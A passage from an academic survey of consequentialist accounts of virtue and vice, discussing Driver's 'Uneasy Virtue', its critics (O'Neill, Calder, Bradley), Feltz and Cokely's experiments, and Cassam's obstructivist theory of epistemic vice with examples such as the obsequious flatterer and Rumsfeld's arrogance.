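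Hartman also concedes that his version fits badly with Driver's view of right action. She holds that the right act is the one that actually produces the best results, so her accounts of acts and traits have the same structure. A philosopher who counts nearby worlds when judging traits but only actual results when judging acts loses that unity. Hartman thinks if Driver is right about acts, a consequentialist may have reason to keep her original theory of virtue and accept its odd implications.

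### Vices of the intellect

Driver extended the theory to the intellect in two papers, "Moral and Epistemic Virtue" (2000) and "The Conflation of Moral and Epistemic Virtue" (2003). Dolin summarises her as holding that intellectual virtues systematically produce mostly true beliefs and intellectual vices mostly false ones. Because the ratio of true to false beliefs is what matters, someone who believes very little has no intellectual vice on this view unless most of those beliefs are false. Cassam later chose a different bad effect, the obstruction of knowledge.

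In her 2003 paper, Driver distinguishes moral virtues from intellectual ones by the good they produce. Other philosophers had distinguished them by their characteristic motives, but Driver replies that neither kind gets its value from motives. According to Carter and Church's *On Epistemic Consequentialism and the Virtue Conflation Problem*, she holds that moral virtues promote the well-being of others, while intellectual virtues produce epistemic good, such as true belief, for the person who has them. The same trait can therefore be a virtue of one kind and a vice of the other. Driver counts modesty as a moral virtue, because it spares other people envy, and as an intellectual vice, because it leaves the modest person with a false belief about himself.

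This division has an awkward result for obsequiousness. The man who knowingly praises a bad poem misleads the poet but not himself. On Driver's account, his trait may therefore be a moral vice, if the poet comes to harm, but it is not an intellectual vice. A blindly charitable reader who admires the same poem does have an intellectual vice if her habit generally misleads her.

Critics have attacked Driver's division of virtues into moral and intellectual according to who benefits. *A Dilemma for Driver on Virtues of Ignorance* reports two of Michael Brady's counterexamples. Honesty is a moral virtue, but a person who is honest with himself gains truth for himself. Open-mindedness is an intellectual virtue, but a teacher who listens open-mindedly to misguided students may help them mature. Carter and Church argue that dividing the virtues this way leads to absurdity, and Wilson (2017), in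 *Avoiding the Conflation of Moral and Intellectual Virtues*, returns to motives to tell the two kinds apart. These arguments concern how to classify virtues and vices, so even if they succeed, a trait might still be a vice because of its effects.

Driver holds that a defect is not an intellectual vice merely because it produces false beliefs. A stupid person may have many false beliefs, but she writes that his stupidity may not be his responsibility. She treats stupidity as a defect of a cognitive faculty, which deserves neither blame nor criticism. People do deserve blame or criticism for narrow-mindedness, because it is a trait of character. Driver adds that people blame stupidity when they think it is wilful and that the stupid person could realistically change.

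This is hard to reconcile with what Driver says about Gage. He didn't choose to become untrustworthy and, as far as anyone knows, could have done nothing about it, yet she calls his untrustworthiness a vice. In the same chapter of *Uneasy Virtue*, she sides with Hume against reserving special moral praise for qualities that people acquire voluntarily, and mentions that people work to develop intelligence. If lack of control excuses the stupid man, it ought to excuse Gage as well. Driver could reply that untrustworthiness belongs to character and stupidity does not, however a person came to have them. She would then need a way other than control to distinguish character from faculty. Effects alone can't distinguish them, because stupidity and narrow-mindedness can both leave a person with mostly false beliefs.

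## Objections to Driver and rival formulations since 2004

In 2004 the journal *Utilitas* published three critical papers by Onora O'Neill, John Skorupski and Michael Slote on Driver's *Uneasy Virtue*, along with her reply, "Response to My Critics". The critics questioned whether good effects are enough for virtue, whether people can tell by reflection whether they are acting well, and whether character traits have effects at all.

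### The exchange in *Utilitas*

Slote, a sympathetic critic, agrees with Driver that some virtues require ignorance and suggests others, including certain virtues of religious faith and the virtue needed to cope with a moral dilemma. But he suspects that blind charity, like Huck Finn's protection of Jim, appeals to us partly because of its motive. If Jane Bennet missed people's faults only because other people bored her, she might be just as pleasant to be around, but few readers would call her charitable.

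Driver can reply that a good motive matters because it makes the good effects reliable. A bored woman might turn unkind as soon as someone annoyed her. This would explain why people look for a good motive, but so would the simpler view that the motive is part of the virtue, and the examples fit both explanations. *What Does Virtue Have to Do with Consequences?* treats Slote's objection as the most important and holds that Driver has no good answer to it. But the objection defeats only one argument for her theory. Someone can give up the examples of Huck and Jane and still hold, with Hume, that helpfulness is a virtue because of what it does for people in distress.

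Skorupski's paper, *Externalism and Self-Governance*, concerns whether people can work out for themselves what is right. If actual effects decide this, careful deliberation may not be enough. A sincere obsequious man could examine his conscience every night, find only affection for his friends, and never learn that his praise is ruining them. Driver accepts this and considers it an advantage of her account. That seems right about character, because the man ought to look at what happens to his friends and not at his own feelings. But he is also harder to blame, since no amount of honest reflection would have shown him that anything was wrong.

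O'Neill (2004), in *Consequences for Non-consequentialists*, thinks that pure consequentialism puts too much weight on success and disregards luck, while its opponents seem to overvalue inner states and undervalue results. Driver's theory deals with luck by counting a trait's typical results, but this works only if traits are real things that have results. O'Neill raises the possibility that they are not. Calling a man obsequious may just be a way of making sense of what he does, rather than naming something inside him that produces his compliments. She suggests that non-consequentialists can use a less demanding theory of action and still recognise that certain states of character regularly go with certain results.

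According to Hartman and Bronson, Driver responded by weakening her claim. A trait now has to make a difference to its good or bad effects but need not cause them, so it is enough that the man would have praised less if he had been less obsequious. Her theory still requires that traits exist, which some philosophers and social psychologists deny. If these sceptics are right, her theory leaves no virtues or vices. Hartman and Bronson doubt that they are, and note that even Gilbert Harman, who had written that character traits do not exist, later agreed that people may differ in relatively narrow ones. A readiness to praise whatever one's friends do is fairly narrow, so Driver could probably still judge it.

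O'Neill also objected that Driver's theory might vindicate the novelist Ayn Rand, who held that selfishness is a virtue. Driver had allowed in *Uneasy Virtue* that a selfish motive could conceivably do a great deal of public good and would then be part of a virtue. In her reply, she says that Rand is mistaken, because selfishness would be a virtue only if its good effects were systematic and outweighed the bad ones, which she finds wildly implausible. *What Does Virtue Have to Do with Consequences?* answers that whether selfishness has such effects depends on how society works. Where rewards and punishments are well designed, a thoroughly selfish person who looks after his long-term interests will consistently behave well. Driver could accept that his selfishness is a virtue in such a place, but his good character would then depend partly on how efficient the police are.

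### Malice that does good

Calder (2007), in *Against Consequentialist Theories of Virtue and Vice*, makes two objections to Bentham's and Driver's theories. The first is that benevolence would be a vice and malice a virtue in the right circumstances. Driver accepts that kindness could be a vice, but Calder thinks that such results are conceptually wrong. People learn what a vice is from examples such as malice, so it is doubtful that a theory on which malice could be a virtue is still about vice.

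Driver can point to chastity, which she argues was a virtue because unchaste women faced disaster, and stopped being one once birth control and paternity tests had removed much of the danger. If traits can stop being virtues in this way, malice could in principle become one. But a critic can say that chastity was only ever a sensible precaution and that people have come to see this. The comparison with malice is also weak, because malice is a wish for someone else to suffer, and people object to that wish as well as to its usual effects.

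Calder's second objection is that these theories leave out the intrinsic nature of the virtues and vices. On Driver's theory, cruelty, laziness and dogmatism need have nothing in common as vices except that they do more harm than good. Calder prefers the theories of Aristotle and Thomas Hurka, which characterise the vices by what they are like in themselves. For Hurka, a virtue is a good attitude towards something good, such as wanting another person to be happy. A malicious man welcomes suffering, and his attitude would still be bad if his malice happened to help people. Calder points out that a consequentialist about right action can accept Hurka's view and count virtues and vices among the goods and evils to weigh when deciding what to do. Calder also allows that a virtuous person may choose between virtues by their results, since this does not commit anyone to saying that virtue consists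 in its results.

Driver could answer that particular traits still have characteristic motives on her theory, such as the wish to harm in malice. That would answer the complaint that she ignores psychology, but Calder could still object that on Driver's theory the wish to harm is no part of what makes malice bad. Calder's alternative, in turn, has trouble with the sincere obsequious man. He wants his friends to be happy, which looks like a good attitude to a good thing, so it is hard to see how a theory like Hurka's could count his obsequiousness as a vice, even if he ruins many of his friends.

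Hartman raises the same worry by comparing two traits. Suppose that the trait of the Mutor beaters and ordinary benevolence do the same amount of good, on average, each time someone acts on them. Driver then has to rank the traits as equals and say that a benevolent person is no better than a beater who is otherwise just like him. Most people would rank benevolence higher. Driver could extend her explanation of the Mutor case and say that people credit good intentions with value that belongs to their usual results.

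A consequentialist who finds that explanation unconvincing could change the theory less than Calder proposes by allowing that virtues can be valuable in themselves as well as for their effects. He could then rank benevolence above the beaters' trait on the ground that goodwill has some value of its own, and still call obsequiousness a vice because of the damage it does.

### Three test cases

*What Does Virtue Have to Do with Consequences?* describes several cases in which the moral quality of a person's inner state doesn't match the effects of his trait. In one, the devil keeps trying to hurt a woman called Sarah, always hoping that his next attempt will work, but God intervenes every time and leaves her better off. The devil seems vicious even though Sarah always benefits.

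Driver has a partial defence, because she counts a trait's effects across everyone who has it. If other malicious beings do mostly harm, the devil's malice is a vice as well. The defence fails if he is the only malicious being in his world, or if wanting to hurt Sarah counts as a separate trait. Hartman and Bronson observe that character traits may be so complex that, if they are divided very finely, each belongs to only one person, in which case only that person's results count. Driver's concession to O'Neill also makes the case harder for her. When she required a trait to cause its effects, she could say that God caused the benefit and the devil did not. If a trait only has to make a difference, the devil's malice meets that condition, because without it God would have had no reason to step in.

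Counting nearby possible worlds doesn't help with the devil either, although it does help with a similar case from Ben Bradley. Bradley imagines a malicious man called Lucky, the only person with this disposition. Lucky sneezes whenever he tries to insult someone, birds block his bullets, and everyone takes his abuse on the internet as irony. He fails by accident, so his malice is still a vice under Hartman's test. The devil fails because God protects Sarah, and God would presumably protect her in nearby worlds too. Bentham could easily condemn the devil, because he judged dispositions by what a person expects to bring about.

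Another case involves schadenfreude, or pleasure in other people's misfortunes. Someone with locked-in syndrome, who is conscious but almost completely paralysed, might feel it every day without it ever affecting anyone. Driver can point to the harm schadenfreude does when other people feel it, and Hartman to nearby worlds in which the patient can act. But anyone who objects to the patient's secret pleasure objects to the pleasure itself, not its possible effects.

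Thomas Nagel would not call harmless schadenfreude a vice, because he thinks that private mental life, taken by itself, is not a proper subject for public moral standards. *What Does Virtue Have to Do with Consequences?* finds this too permissive and suggests that virtue and vice are not symmetrical. Virtue requires at least a commitment to avoid doing harm, but a person can keep that commitment and still have a vice. A secretly envious woman may have a flawed character even if she is determined never to act on her envy, though her flaw would be slight compared with that of an envious person who has no such scruple. An externalist could also concede that harmless schadenfreude is not a vice, which is much easier to accept than the idea of a virtuous devil.

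Well-meant traits that do harm favour Driver's account. A parent lives at a time when everyone beats their children. She does not want to beat hers but does so because she believes that responsible parents do. Given what people around her believe, her thinking and motives may not be at fault. Driver can call her disposition a vice if it does mostly harm. An internalist who looks only at motives must either find a hidden fault in hers or approve of her character. The paper holds that a disposition like hers was never a virtue but leaves open whether she has a vice, since she may not be to blame. The obsequious man who grew up believing that kind people never criticise is in much the same position.

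Some ordinary words for faults already fit Driver's account because they require no bad motive. Mrs Malaprop, a character in Sheridan's play *The Rivals*, may want to be tactful, but if she keeps offending people, she is tactless. One could reply that tact is a social skill and that tactlessness is not a moral fault, but kindness takes skill too. After the physician Azra Raza's husband died, a friend who was probably trying to be kind told her not to worry because she would soon be reunited with him.

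### Compared with what?

Driver asks whether a trait does more good than harm. Bradley argued in 2005 that virtue consequentialists should instead compare a trait's consequences with those of a relevant alternative trait. On his view, the trait is a virtue if its consequences are better and a vice if they are worse, and people who call a trait a virtue or a vice are making this comparison, usually without saying so. Bradley also counts what a trait would do in circumstances that are not actual, as Hartman later did.

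Bradley argues against Driver's test by describing Horribleland, a country where resources are scarce, earthquakes and floods are constant, and monsters attack people everywhere. Even the best character can reduce the suffering there only a little. If a virtue must produce more good than harm, a woman who devotes her life to relieving pain in Horribleland may have no virtues. On Bradley's view, her compassion is a virtue because it has better consequences than indifference or spite would.

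Hartman and Bronson think that Driver can reach the same verdict because she counts the prevention of harm as a good. Chastity was supposed to be a virtue because it prevented disasters. If compassion did more harm than good in Horribleland even when the harm it prevented was counted, they are prepared to say that there are no virtues there, since many philosophers think that virtue requires somewhat favorable circumstances. They credit Krister Bykvist with the objection that everyone in Horribleland might then be a bad person.

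Their defence also brings Driver closer to Bradley than it first appears. The claim that compassion prevents suffering is comparative, because it means that there would have been more suffering without compassion. The claim that a trait makes a difference is also comparative. The remaining dispute is whether to compare a trait with its absence or with some other trait.

Whether a trait counts as a virtue or a vice can depend on whether a theorist counts occasions or adds up amounts of good and harm. Suppose an obsequious man praises his friends 1,000 times, with results typical of obsequious people. On 700 occasions the praise cheers someone up and does 1 unit of good. On the other 300, someone relies on it and loses 4 units. Most of the compliments help, so a theorist who counted occasions would call the trait a virtue. But the harm comes to 1,200 units and the good to only 700, so a theorist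 who added up the amounts would call it a vice. Driver's phrase "more good than not" suggests adding up, though someone might take her word "systematically" to mean counting occasions.

The obsequious man's total of minus 500 rests on the assumption that his friends would have gained and lost nothing if he had kept quiet. A candid friend might speak on the same 1,000 occasions. On 700 of them his remarks sting and do 1 unit of harm each time, and on the other 300 they save the listener from a mistake and do 3 units of good each time. His total is plus 200, which is 700 units better than the obsequious man's. A bully who sneered at everything might end up at minus 2,000. On Bradley's view, obsequiousness is then a vice compared with candour and a virtue compared with bullying.

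Driver and Bradley can also disagree about a trait even when they agree about all its effects. If each bad outcome did 2 units of harm instead of 4, the total harm would fall to 600 and the obsequious man's net total would rise to plus 100. Driver would then have to call his trait a virtue, but if the candid friend's total stayed at plus 200, Bradley could still call obsequiousness a vice by comparison with candour.

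Bradley's view fits the way people complain about flatterers, since they generally wish the flatterer had been frank. It also helps with another objection to Driver. Few traits do exactly as much good as harm, so her theory seems to make almost every trait either a virtue or a vice, whereas people usually think of a virtue as an excellence. Bradley can set a higher standard for virtue by choosing a better trait for comparison. However, he cannot call obsequiousness a vice until he has chosen an alternative, and people may reasonably disagree about which alternative is relevant. For example, someone whose other acquaintances all sneer at him may be glad of an obsequious friend.

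Bradley also finds it odd to judge one person's trait by its effects in other people. Honesty may have good effects in general and bad ones in a diplomat, so he calls the diplomat's honesty a virtue in one sense and a vice in another. Hartman and Bronson reply that ordinary thinking about virtue does not include the second sense. They would say either that honesty's good effects elsewhere outweigh its bad effects in diplomacy, or that diplomacy is a separate context with its own virtues.

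### What people without philosophical training think

Both sides in this debate appeal to ordinary opinion. Feltz and Cokely (2013), in *Virtue or consequences*, tested those appeals in four experiments. In one, each participant read one of four descriptions of Pat, a person with an unnamed character trait. When Pat acts on it, good things happen 100%, 51%, 10% or 0% of the time, and bad things happen the rest of the time. The good things include people trusting Pat and feeling protected, while the bad things include people feeling humiliated and unsafe. Participants rated from 1 to 6 how far they agreed that the trait was a virtue, and they agreed more strongly the more often it did good.

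An internalist could object that participants had guessed Pat's motives from the results. Feltz and Cokely therefore ran a version in which Pat was often unaware of the results, through no fault of Pat's. In another version, Pat never knew of the results, and the trait made Pat either want to help others or feel indifferent to them. Agreement still rose with the share of good results, whether Pat wanted to help or was indifferent. The researchers conclude that neither a purely internalist nor a purely externalist view matches ordinary judgment, but that external factors matter far more to people than internal ones.

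An earlier experiment by the same two researchers seems to support the opposite conclusion. Participants compared two hospital workers who had each witnessed ten medical errors. Both workers knew that each report would close the hospital for a week. John worked out that the best consequences and the right moral rule both required him to report only one error. William reported all ten because he was just and honest. On a scale where 1 favoured John's action and 7 favoured William's, the average answer was 5.29. But the two men also reported different numbers of errors, so some participants may just have disliked leaving nine unreported.

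The experiments with Pat are better controlled, but they support externalism about virtue more than externalism about vice. A participant could deny that Pat's trait is a virtue without thinking it a vice, and an indifferent Pat is very different from a malicious devil. The descriptions also specify how often the trait does good but not how much, so the experiments can't show whether people would judge it by counting the 700 welcome compliments or by adding up the size of the 300 losses.

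### Neither virtuous nor vicious

Feltz and Cokely's results might suggest a compromise in which virtue requires both good motives and good effects. *What Does Virtue Have to Do with Consequences?* rejects a simple combination of the two because it would not explain how they are connected. The paper instead connects them through a person's reasons. Someone has a virtue if the considerations that make his kind of behaviour worth encouraging, chiefly its consequences, also motivate him. A man who helps others, for example, has the virtue of helpfulness if he does so for their sake. He need not know that he is acting rightly. Huck Finn qualifies because something like a wish to help Jim escape motivates him, even though he thinks helping is wrong.

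The paper places a large class of non-vicious dispositions between virtue and vice. Kant described a grocer who is honest only because honesty is good for business. If this grocer pursues profit only in ways that do not harm others, he is minimally decent. His disposition is permissible but earns him no particular credit, though praising him may usefully encourage other grocers. A researcher who works hard for fame belongs in the same class. Jane, by contrast, pursues her own interests whether or not anyone gets hurt. By luck, her interests have always coincided with everyone else's, so she has never done anything wrong. On the paper's account, she is still callous, and luck has merely hidden her vice.

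A consequentialist could distinguish Jane from the grocer without mentioning motives. If their interests conflicted with other people's, Jane would do harm and the grocer would not, and Hartman's test counts such possibilities when they are close enough to the actual world. Hartman would have more trouble explaining why the grocer falls short of virtue. The grocer's self-interest, limited by his scruples, may be as reliable as kindness, and if it does as much good, a theory that judges traits by their effects gives no reason to rank it lower.

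The paper also objects that Driver excludes unthinking robots only by stipulation. She holds that a virtuous being must be able to form intentions, but if it does not matter whether those intentions are good or bad, it is unclear why the being needs any. She might appeal to the ordinary meaning of "virtue", but the paper replies that this meaning includes good motives as well. Hartman and Bronson similarly suspect that she restricts virtue to character traits to fit common intuitions, since nothing in her theory explains why a hair colour that did good could not be a virtue.

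Another of the paper's arguments is less convincing. Driver writes that even if good intentions always improved a trait's consequences, traits without them could still be virtues. Only a maximiser, she adds, would limit virtue to "the best traits". The paper takes this as an admission that good intentions have a value of their own, but by "the best traits" she may only mean those with the best consequences.

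The sincere obsequious man could fall into the middle class. His obsequiousness cannot be a virtue, because there is no good reason to praise a ruinous business plan, whatever his motive. But if he is committed to doing no harm and is mistaken only about what his praise does, he seems closer to the grocer than to Jane. On this account, bad effects can stop a trait from being a virtue without making it a vice.

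## Cassam's account of epistemic vice, 2016 to 2019

Cassam agrees with Driver that a trait's effects make it bad, but he counts a bad trait as a vice only if people can fairly criticise it. He first described these effects as damage to inquiry and later as the loss of knowledge.

### From inquiry to knowledge

In *Vice Epistemology* (*The Monist*, 2016), Cassam invents Oliver, a conspiracy theorist who believes that government agents brought down the World Trade Center with explosives on 11 September 2001. Oliver can give reasons, such as a website's false claim that aircraft couldn't have destroyed the towers, but citing the claim doesn't explain why he found it convincing. Cassam's explanation is that Oliver is gullible about conspiracy websites and cynical about genuine experts, so he takes bad evidence for good and treats every rebuttal as part of the plot.

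On the 2016 account, such traits are vices because they impede "effective and responsible inquiry", a phrase Cassam takes from the philosopher Christopher Hookway. Inquiry is the attempt to find things out. The definition would be circular if responsible inquiry just meant inquiry as an intellectually virtuous person would conduct it, so Cassam defines "effective" and "responsible" separately. Effective inquiry tends to produce knowledge. A responsible inquirer follows the evidence, takes due care and has the necessary skills, much like a responsible driver. This avoids circularity better for effectiveness than for responsibility, since taking care and following the evidence sound like intellectual virtues themselves.

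By *Vice Ontology* (2017), Cassam had dropped inquiry from his definition of epistemic vice. He now defined an epistemic vice as a trait that obstructs knowledge, and called the view obstructivism. Dolin suggests that he made the change because of the threat of circularity. The new definition also covers people who aren't inquiring into anything, such as an expert who finished her research years ago but is so long-winded that nobody learns from her. But the change is smaller than it looks, because Cassam had already explained effective inquiry in terms of knowledge.

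### The definition and its parts

*The Anatomy of Vice*, the opening chapter of Cassam's book *Vices of the Mind* (2019), defines an epistemic vice as a "blameworthy or otherwise reprehensible" character trait, attitude or way of thinking that systematically makes knowledge harder to gain, keep or share.

For Cassam, a character trait is a stable disposition to act, think and feel in certain ways, and his main example is closed-mindedness. An attitude is a posture towards something in particular, so a man may be prejudiced against one group without being a prejudiced person in general. Wishful thinking is a way of thinking in which desires count for more than evidence, and most people do it now and then. Some vices can take more than one form, since a person may have an arrogant character or only an arrogant attitude towards certain people. Cassam is willing to add further kinds of vice if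 they meet the other conditions.

Cassam also counts minor faults as epistemic vices. The philosopher Linda Zagzebski thinks of a vice as a quality that people might mention when describing someone who has died, but Cassam finds this too strict. Few obituaries mention that someone was pedantic or obscure, yet these faults make it harder for others to learn from that person.

Arrogance obstructs the gaining of knowledge because an arrogant person won't listen to people who know better. Prejudice can obstruct even knowledge gained by sight, since a prejudiced witness may see a crime and identify the wrong man. Gullibility can make people lose knowledge they already have. Cassam imagines an intelligence analyst who knows that Iraq has no weapons of mass destruction, hears the opposite from a plainly untrustworthy source, and changes his mind. Vices can also prevent people from sharing knowledge,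 because an audience may be too prejudiced to believe an expert, or the expert may be too arrogant for anyone to want to listen.

The man who knowingly praises a bad poem has no intellectual vice on Driver's account, but he may have one on Cassam's, because he stops the poet from learning that the poem is bad. Cassam also says that epistemic vices harm their possessors as knowers, which fits this case badly because the man loses no knowledge of his own by flattering the poet. But if long-windedness is a vice because of what it does to listeners, harm to other people's knowledge ought to be enough to make a trait a vice.

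### When a vice protects knowledge

Like Driver, Cassam judges traits by the effects they systematically have in the actual world. He told the interviewer Richard Marshall, in *Vices of the Mind*, that "systematically" doesn't mean "invariably". Dogmatism is a test case for this part of the definition because the philosopher Saul Kripke argued that it can protect knowledge by leading people to dismiss Holocaust deniers' detailed arguments without further thought.

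Beatson, Joly Chock and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Epistemic Vices*, set out three claims that can't all be true: dogmatism is an epistemic vice, epistemic vices obstruct knowledge, and dogmatism doesn't obstruct knowledge. Cassam rejects the third. He thinks dogmatism protects knowledge in some cases but systematically obstructs it. In *Epistemic Vices and Conspiracy Theories* (2018), a post for the Blog of the APA, he accepts that philosophers might have to stop calling dogmatism a vice if it turned out to promote knowledge systematically.

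Cassam's other reply is to deny that the helpful trait is the vice. The journalist Louis Heren advised reporters to ask why a politician who confides in them is lying. This sounds like a prejudice that helps reporters discover the truth. Cassam answers that if Heren had learned from experience how often politicians lie, his suspicion was a sound rule of thumb. A reporter who suspects politicians only because he dislikes them doesn't know that they are lying, even when they are, because he has no good grounds for thinking so. According to Tanesini's (2020) review, *Vices of the Mind, by Quassim Cassam*, Cassam makes a similar distinction between dogmatism and firmness. A firm person has good reason to prefer his settled view and, before giving it up, tests whether he can answer an objection to it.

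Each of these distinctions is plausible, but together they make it hard to find a case that could count against Cassam's view. If someone seems to gain knowledge through dogmatism or prejudice, he can reply that the trait responsible was actually firmness or experience, or that the resulting belief wasn't knowledge. His claim that dogmatism obstructs knowledge therefore depends partly on how he defines dogmatism and knowledge, and only partly on what dogmatic people are observed to get wrong.

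### Three ways to obstruct knowledge

Cassam thinks a person knows something only if it is true, they believe it, and their confidence in it is justified. They need not be certain, but they must be ready to rely on the belief when deciding what to do. Their confidence is justified only if the belief comes from a reliable method and they have a rational basis for it. A vice can prevent knowledge by interfering with any of these conditions.

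The first way is to leave someone with too little confidence to believe. In the interview with Marshall, Cassam describes parents who were confident that the MMR vaccine was safe until false stories linked it to autism. They then stopped vaccinating their children. On his view, they no longer knew that the vaccine was safe, although it still was. Someone with the vice of underconfidence gives up true and well-founded beliefs like this one far too easily.

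A vice can also make someone's beliefs less likely to be true. An arrogant, closed-minded inquirer ignores corrections, so she is more likely to end up with false beliefs than a humble, open-minded one. This is the only one of the three effects that matters to Driver.

Finally, a vice can take away a person's justification for a belief, even a true one. Suppose a dogmatic man adopts 100 beliefs from his father and refuses to consider any evidence against them. By luck, 90 are true, and other dogmatic people do equally well. Driver would have to say their dogmatism is not an intellectual vice, because it leaves them with mostly true beliefs. As Dolin explains, Cassam can still call it a vice, because he thinks beliefs held dogmatically are unjustified, so the man doesn't know even the 90 true ones.

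In an older thought experiment by James Montmarquet, a demon arranges the world so that careless thinkers usually reach the truth and careful ones don't. In Cassam's version, Galileo is careful and mostly wrong, while his lazy, closed-minded brother Schmalileo is mostly right. If we judge traits by the true beliefs they produce, Schmalileo's laziness seems to be a virtue in that world. Driver could accept this, as she accepts similar results about kindness. Cassam replies that neither brother has knowledge, since Galileo's beliefs are false and Schmalileo's are unjustified. He blames the demon for Galileo's failure, but blames Schmalileo's failure on his own character. The brothers have equally little knowledge, though, so to tell which of them has the vices, Cassam also has to consider why each lacks it.

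### Arrogance and the Iraq war

Cassam's main political example comes from *Fiasco*, Thomas Ricks's book about the American invasion of Iraq in 2003. Senior officers, including the Army's chief of staff, Eric Shinseki, argued that pacifying the country would take at least 300,000 troops. According to Cassam, Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld and his deputy, Paul Wolfowitz, insisted on fewer than 40,000. Wolfowitz called the higher estimates "wildly off the mark". Rumsfeld attributed military dissent to ignorance and named Shinseki's successor 14 months before Shinseki was due to retire. When looting broke out in Baghdad, the American forces lacked the resources to stop it.

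Rumsfeld's belief that a small force would be enough was false, so it wasn't knowledge. It was also unjustified, because he had dismissed the people best placed to advise him, and it would have been unjustified even if the occupation had gone smoothly. If Shinseki knew how many troops the task required, Rumsfeld's arrogance also prevented Shinseki from passing that knowledge on. None of this requires Rumsfeld to have wanted to remain ignorant, and he presumably wanted to know how many troops he needed.

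The example depends on Ricks's account of Rumsfeld's character, which Cassam admits some readers will reject. Other explanations are less personal. The philosopher Sally Haslanger stresses that people's positions in organisations limit what they do, and Rumsfeld ran a department with its own traditions and links to arms manufacturers. Ordinary cognitive biases also contributed to the wider failure. A Senate committee reported in 2004 that intelligence analysts had accepted evidence of Iraqi weapons programmes more readily than evidence against them.

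Cassam accepts that such factors matter but doubts that anyone else in Rumsfeld's job would have treated Shinseki as he did. That seems reasonable, though a single case can show only that arrogance obstructed knowledge once. To show that it does so systematically, Cassam argues more generally that few people can answer complicated questions alone and that arrogant people are bad at learning from others.

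### No bad motive required

Cassam rejects both of the motive-based views Crerar describes, at least for epistemic vices. He sees no reason to think these vices come from a desire for ignorance or from too weak a desire for knowledge. Oliver, for example, wants to know what happened in the attacks and spends much of his spare time studying them. Cassam thinks Oliver's motive is fine but his way of trying to find out is hopeless.

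Some epistemic vices do have typical motives. The psychologist Arie Kruglanski connects closed-mindedness with a need for closure, the desire for a firm answer in place of confusion or ambiguity. Cassam doesn't think this desire is bad in itself. It can even be useful, but it becomes a problem when it gets in the way of knowledge. Bentham treated the wish to be liked similarly.

Other vices have no single motive. One person may cling to a political doctrine because he can't bear uncertainty, and another because it is part of his identity, but Cassam can call both dogmatic. Some authors write obscurely to seem deep, while others have no motive for it. Nobody seems to have a motive for being foolish. A defender of motives could reply that obscurity and foolishness are therefore not vices. Cassam is more confident that they are vices than that every vice needs a motive, so he rejects the motive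 requirement. Tanesini thinks Cassam overlooks motives that people hide from themselves.

### Blame and criticism

Cassam uses "reprehensible" to mean deserving some criticism, which may be mild. Blame is harder to justify, because a person is to blame for a vice only if it is harmful and he is responsible for it. Cassam describes two ways of being responsible.

One way to be responsible for a vice is to be responsible for acquiring it, for example through one's own past choices. Zagzebski thinks people acquire vices, as they do virtues, over time and through their own efforts. Cassam finds this plausible for open-mindedness, which people can practise until it becomes a habit. But nobody has to practise being arrogant, and he thinks most people are not responsible for acquiring their epistemic vices.

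The second is responsibility for failing to revise the vice, which requires control over it. Beatson and colleagues list the three kinds of control that Cassam distinguishes. People have voluntary control over raising an arm, because they do it only if they choose to. They have evaluative control over their beliefs, as when a driver hears about heavy traffic and changes her mind about how long a journey will take. They have managerial control over things they can deliberately rearrange, such as the furniture in a room.

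Nobody can stop being closed-minded at will, but Cassam thinks people can often manage their characters indirectly. In an example from Tanesini's review, a bad listener might practise restating in his own words what others have said. The change has to come from the person's own mental efforts, so being able to cure a fault with a drug would not make someone responsible for it in this sense.

Some vices keep people from noticing that they have them. A closed-minded person, for example, may be too closed-minded to recognize the fault, and so can't work on it. Tanesini reports that, for Cassam, such a person can still be to blame for the vice if they are at fault for not knowing about it.

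The indoctrinated dogmatist has a much better excuse. In Battaly's version of the case, he is a young man in Pakistan's Swat Valley who is dogmatic largely through bad luck, including his indoctrination by the Taliban. Cassam adds that the young man may be unable to change. He may not recognise his dogmatism or see anything wrong with it, and even if he did, he might have no practical way of overcoming it among people who constantly encourage it. If so, he is not responsible for acquiring the vice or for keeping it, and he is not to blame.

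Cassam gives two reasons for still criticising the young man's dogmatism as a vice. One is that dogmatism is not inherently unchangeable, so other people can be to blame for their own dogmatism. This explains why dogmatism belongs on a list of vices, but gives little reason to criticise this particular man. Cassam's more important reason is that even incurable dogmatism would reflect badly on the young man, because it defines what kind of thinker he is.

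This explanation works less well for the minor vices. Cassam allows that pedantry and long-windedness may not define who a person is, so he needs some other reason why they reflect badly on people. He also asks whether critics in such cases are criticising the person or only the vice, but he doesn't settle this in the opening chapter. Someone could deplore the young man's dogmatism while feeling only sympathy for him, but Cassam's claim that the dogmatism reflects badly on him seems to require more than disapproval of the vice.

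### Obstacles to knowledge that are not vices

Many conditions obstruct knowledge without being vices. A person who has been blind from birth can't know how things look, and insomnia can make people inattentive. Cassam excludes both because they are not intellectual defects and nobody can reasonably criticise people for having them. Forgetfulness is closer to an intellectual defect, but he excludes it too, unless it shows carelessness or ill will, in which case those deserve the criticism. He also doubts that forgetfulness obstructs knowledge overall, since forgetting useless facts makes room for new ones.

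The same reasoning excludes Alzheimer's disease, which is a clearer case than any of these. The disease affects the intellect and regularly destroys knowledge that people badly need, so nobody could defend it as making room for more. But patients can't reverse it through their own mental efforts, and it would be cruel and unreasonable to think less of them for it. On Cassam's view, then, even systematic and severe obstruction of knowledge is not sufficient for vice.

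Cassam agrees with Driver that stupidity, in the sense of low intelligence, is not a vice. But he counts foolishness, the other sense of the word, as a vice, because people who call someone foolish usually assume that person could and should have known better.

How much control a person has over a condition doesn't always determine whether it is a vice. The young man in the Swat Valley may have as little control over his dogmatism as a patient has over Alzheimer's disease, and both conditions obstruct knowledge. To count only the dogmatism as a vice, Cassam has to say that it is part of who the young man is as a thinker, while the disease is not part of who the patient is. This is a claim about their minds, so he can't identify vices by their effects alone, even though he uses those effects to explain why vices are bad.

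Like the young man, the sincere obsequious man may have no realistic chance of changing. His praise regularly keeps his friends from learning the truth, so Cassam can call his obsequiousness an epistemic vice if it reflects badly on him as a thinker, but not if it is more like a poor memory.

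## Objections to obstructivism, 2018 to 2025

Under Cassam's obstructivism, an epistemic vice must systematically obstruct knowledge and deserve criticism. Critics have described vices that seem not to obstruct knowledge, and people who lose a great deal of knowledge through their own traits but seem to have no vice. They have also questioned why a theory that judges traits by their effects should also require them to deserve criticism.

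### Vices that seem to obstruct nothing

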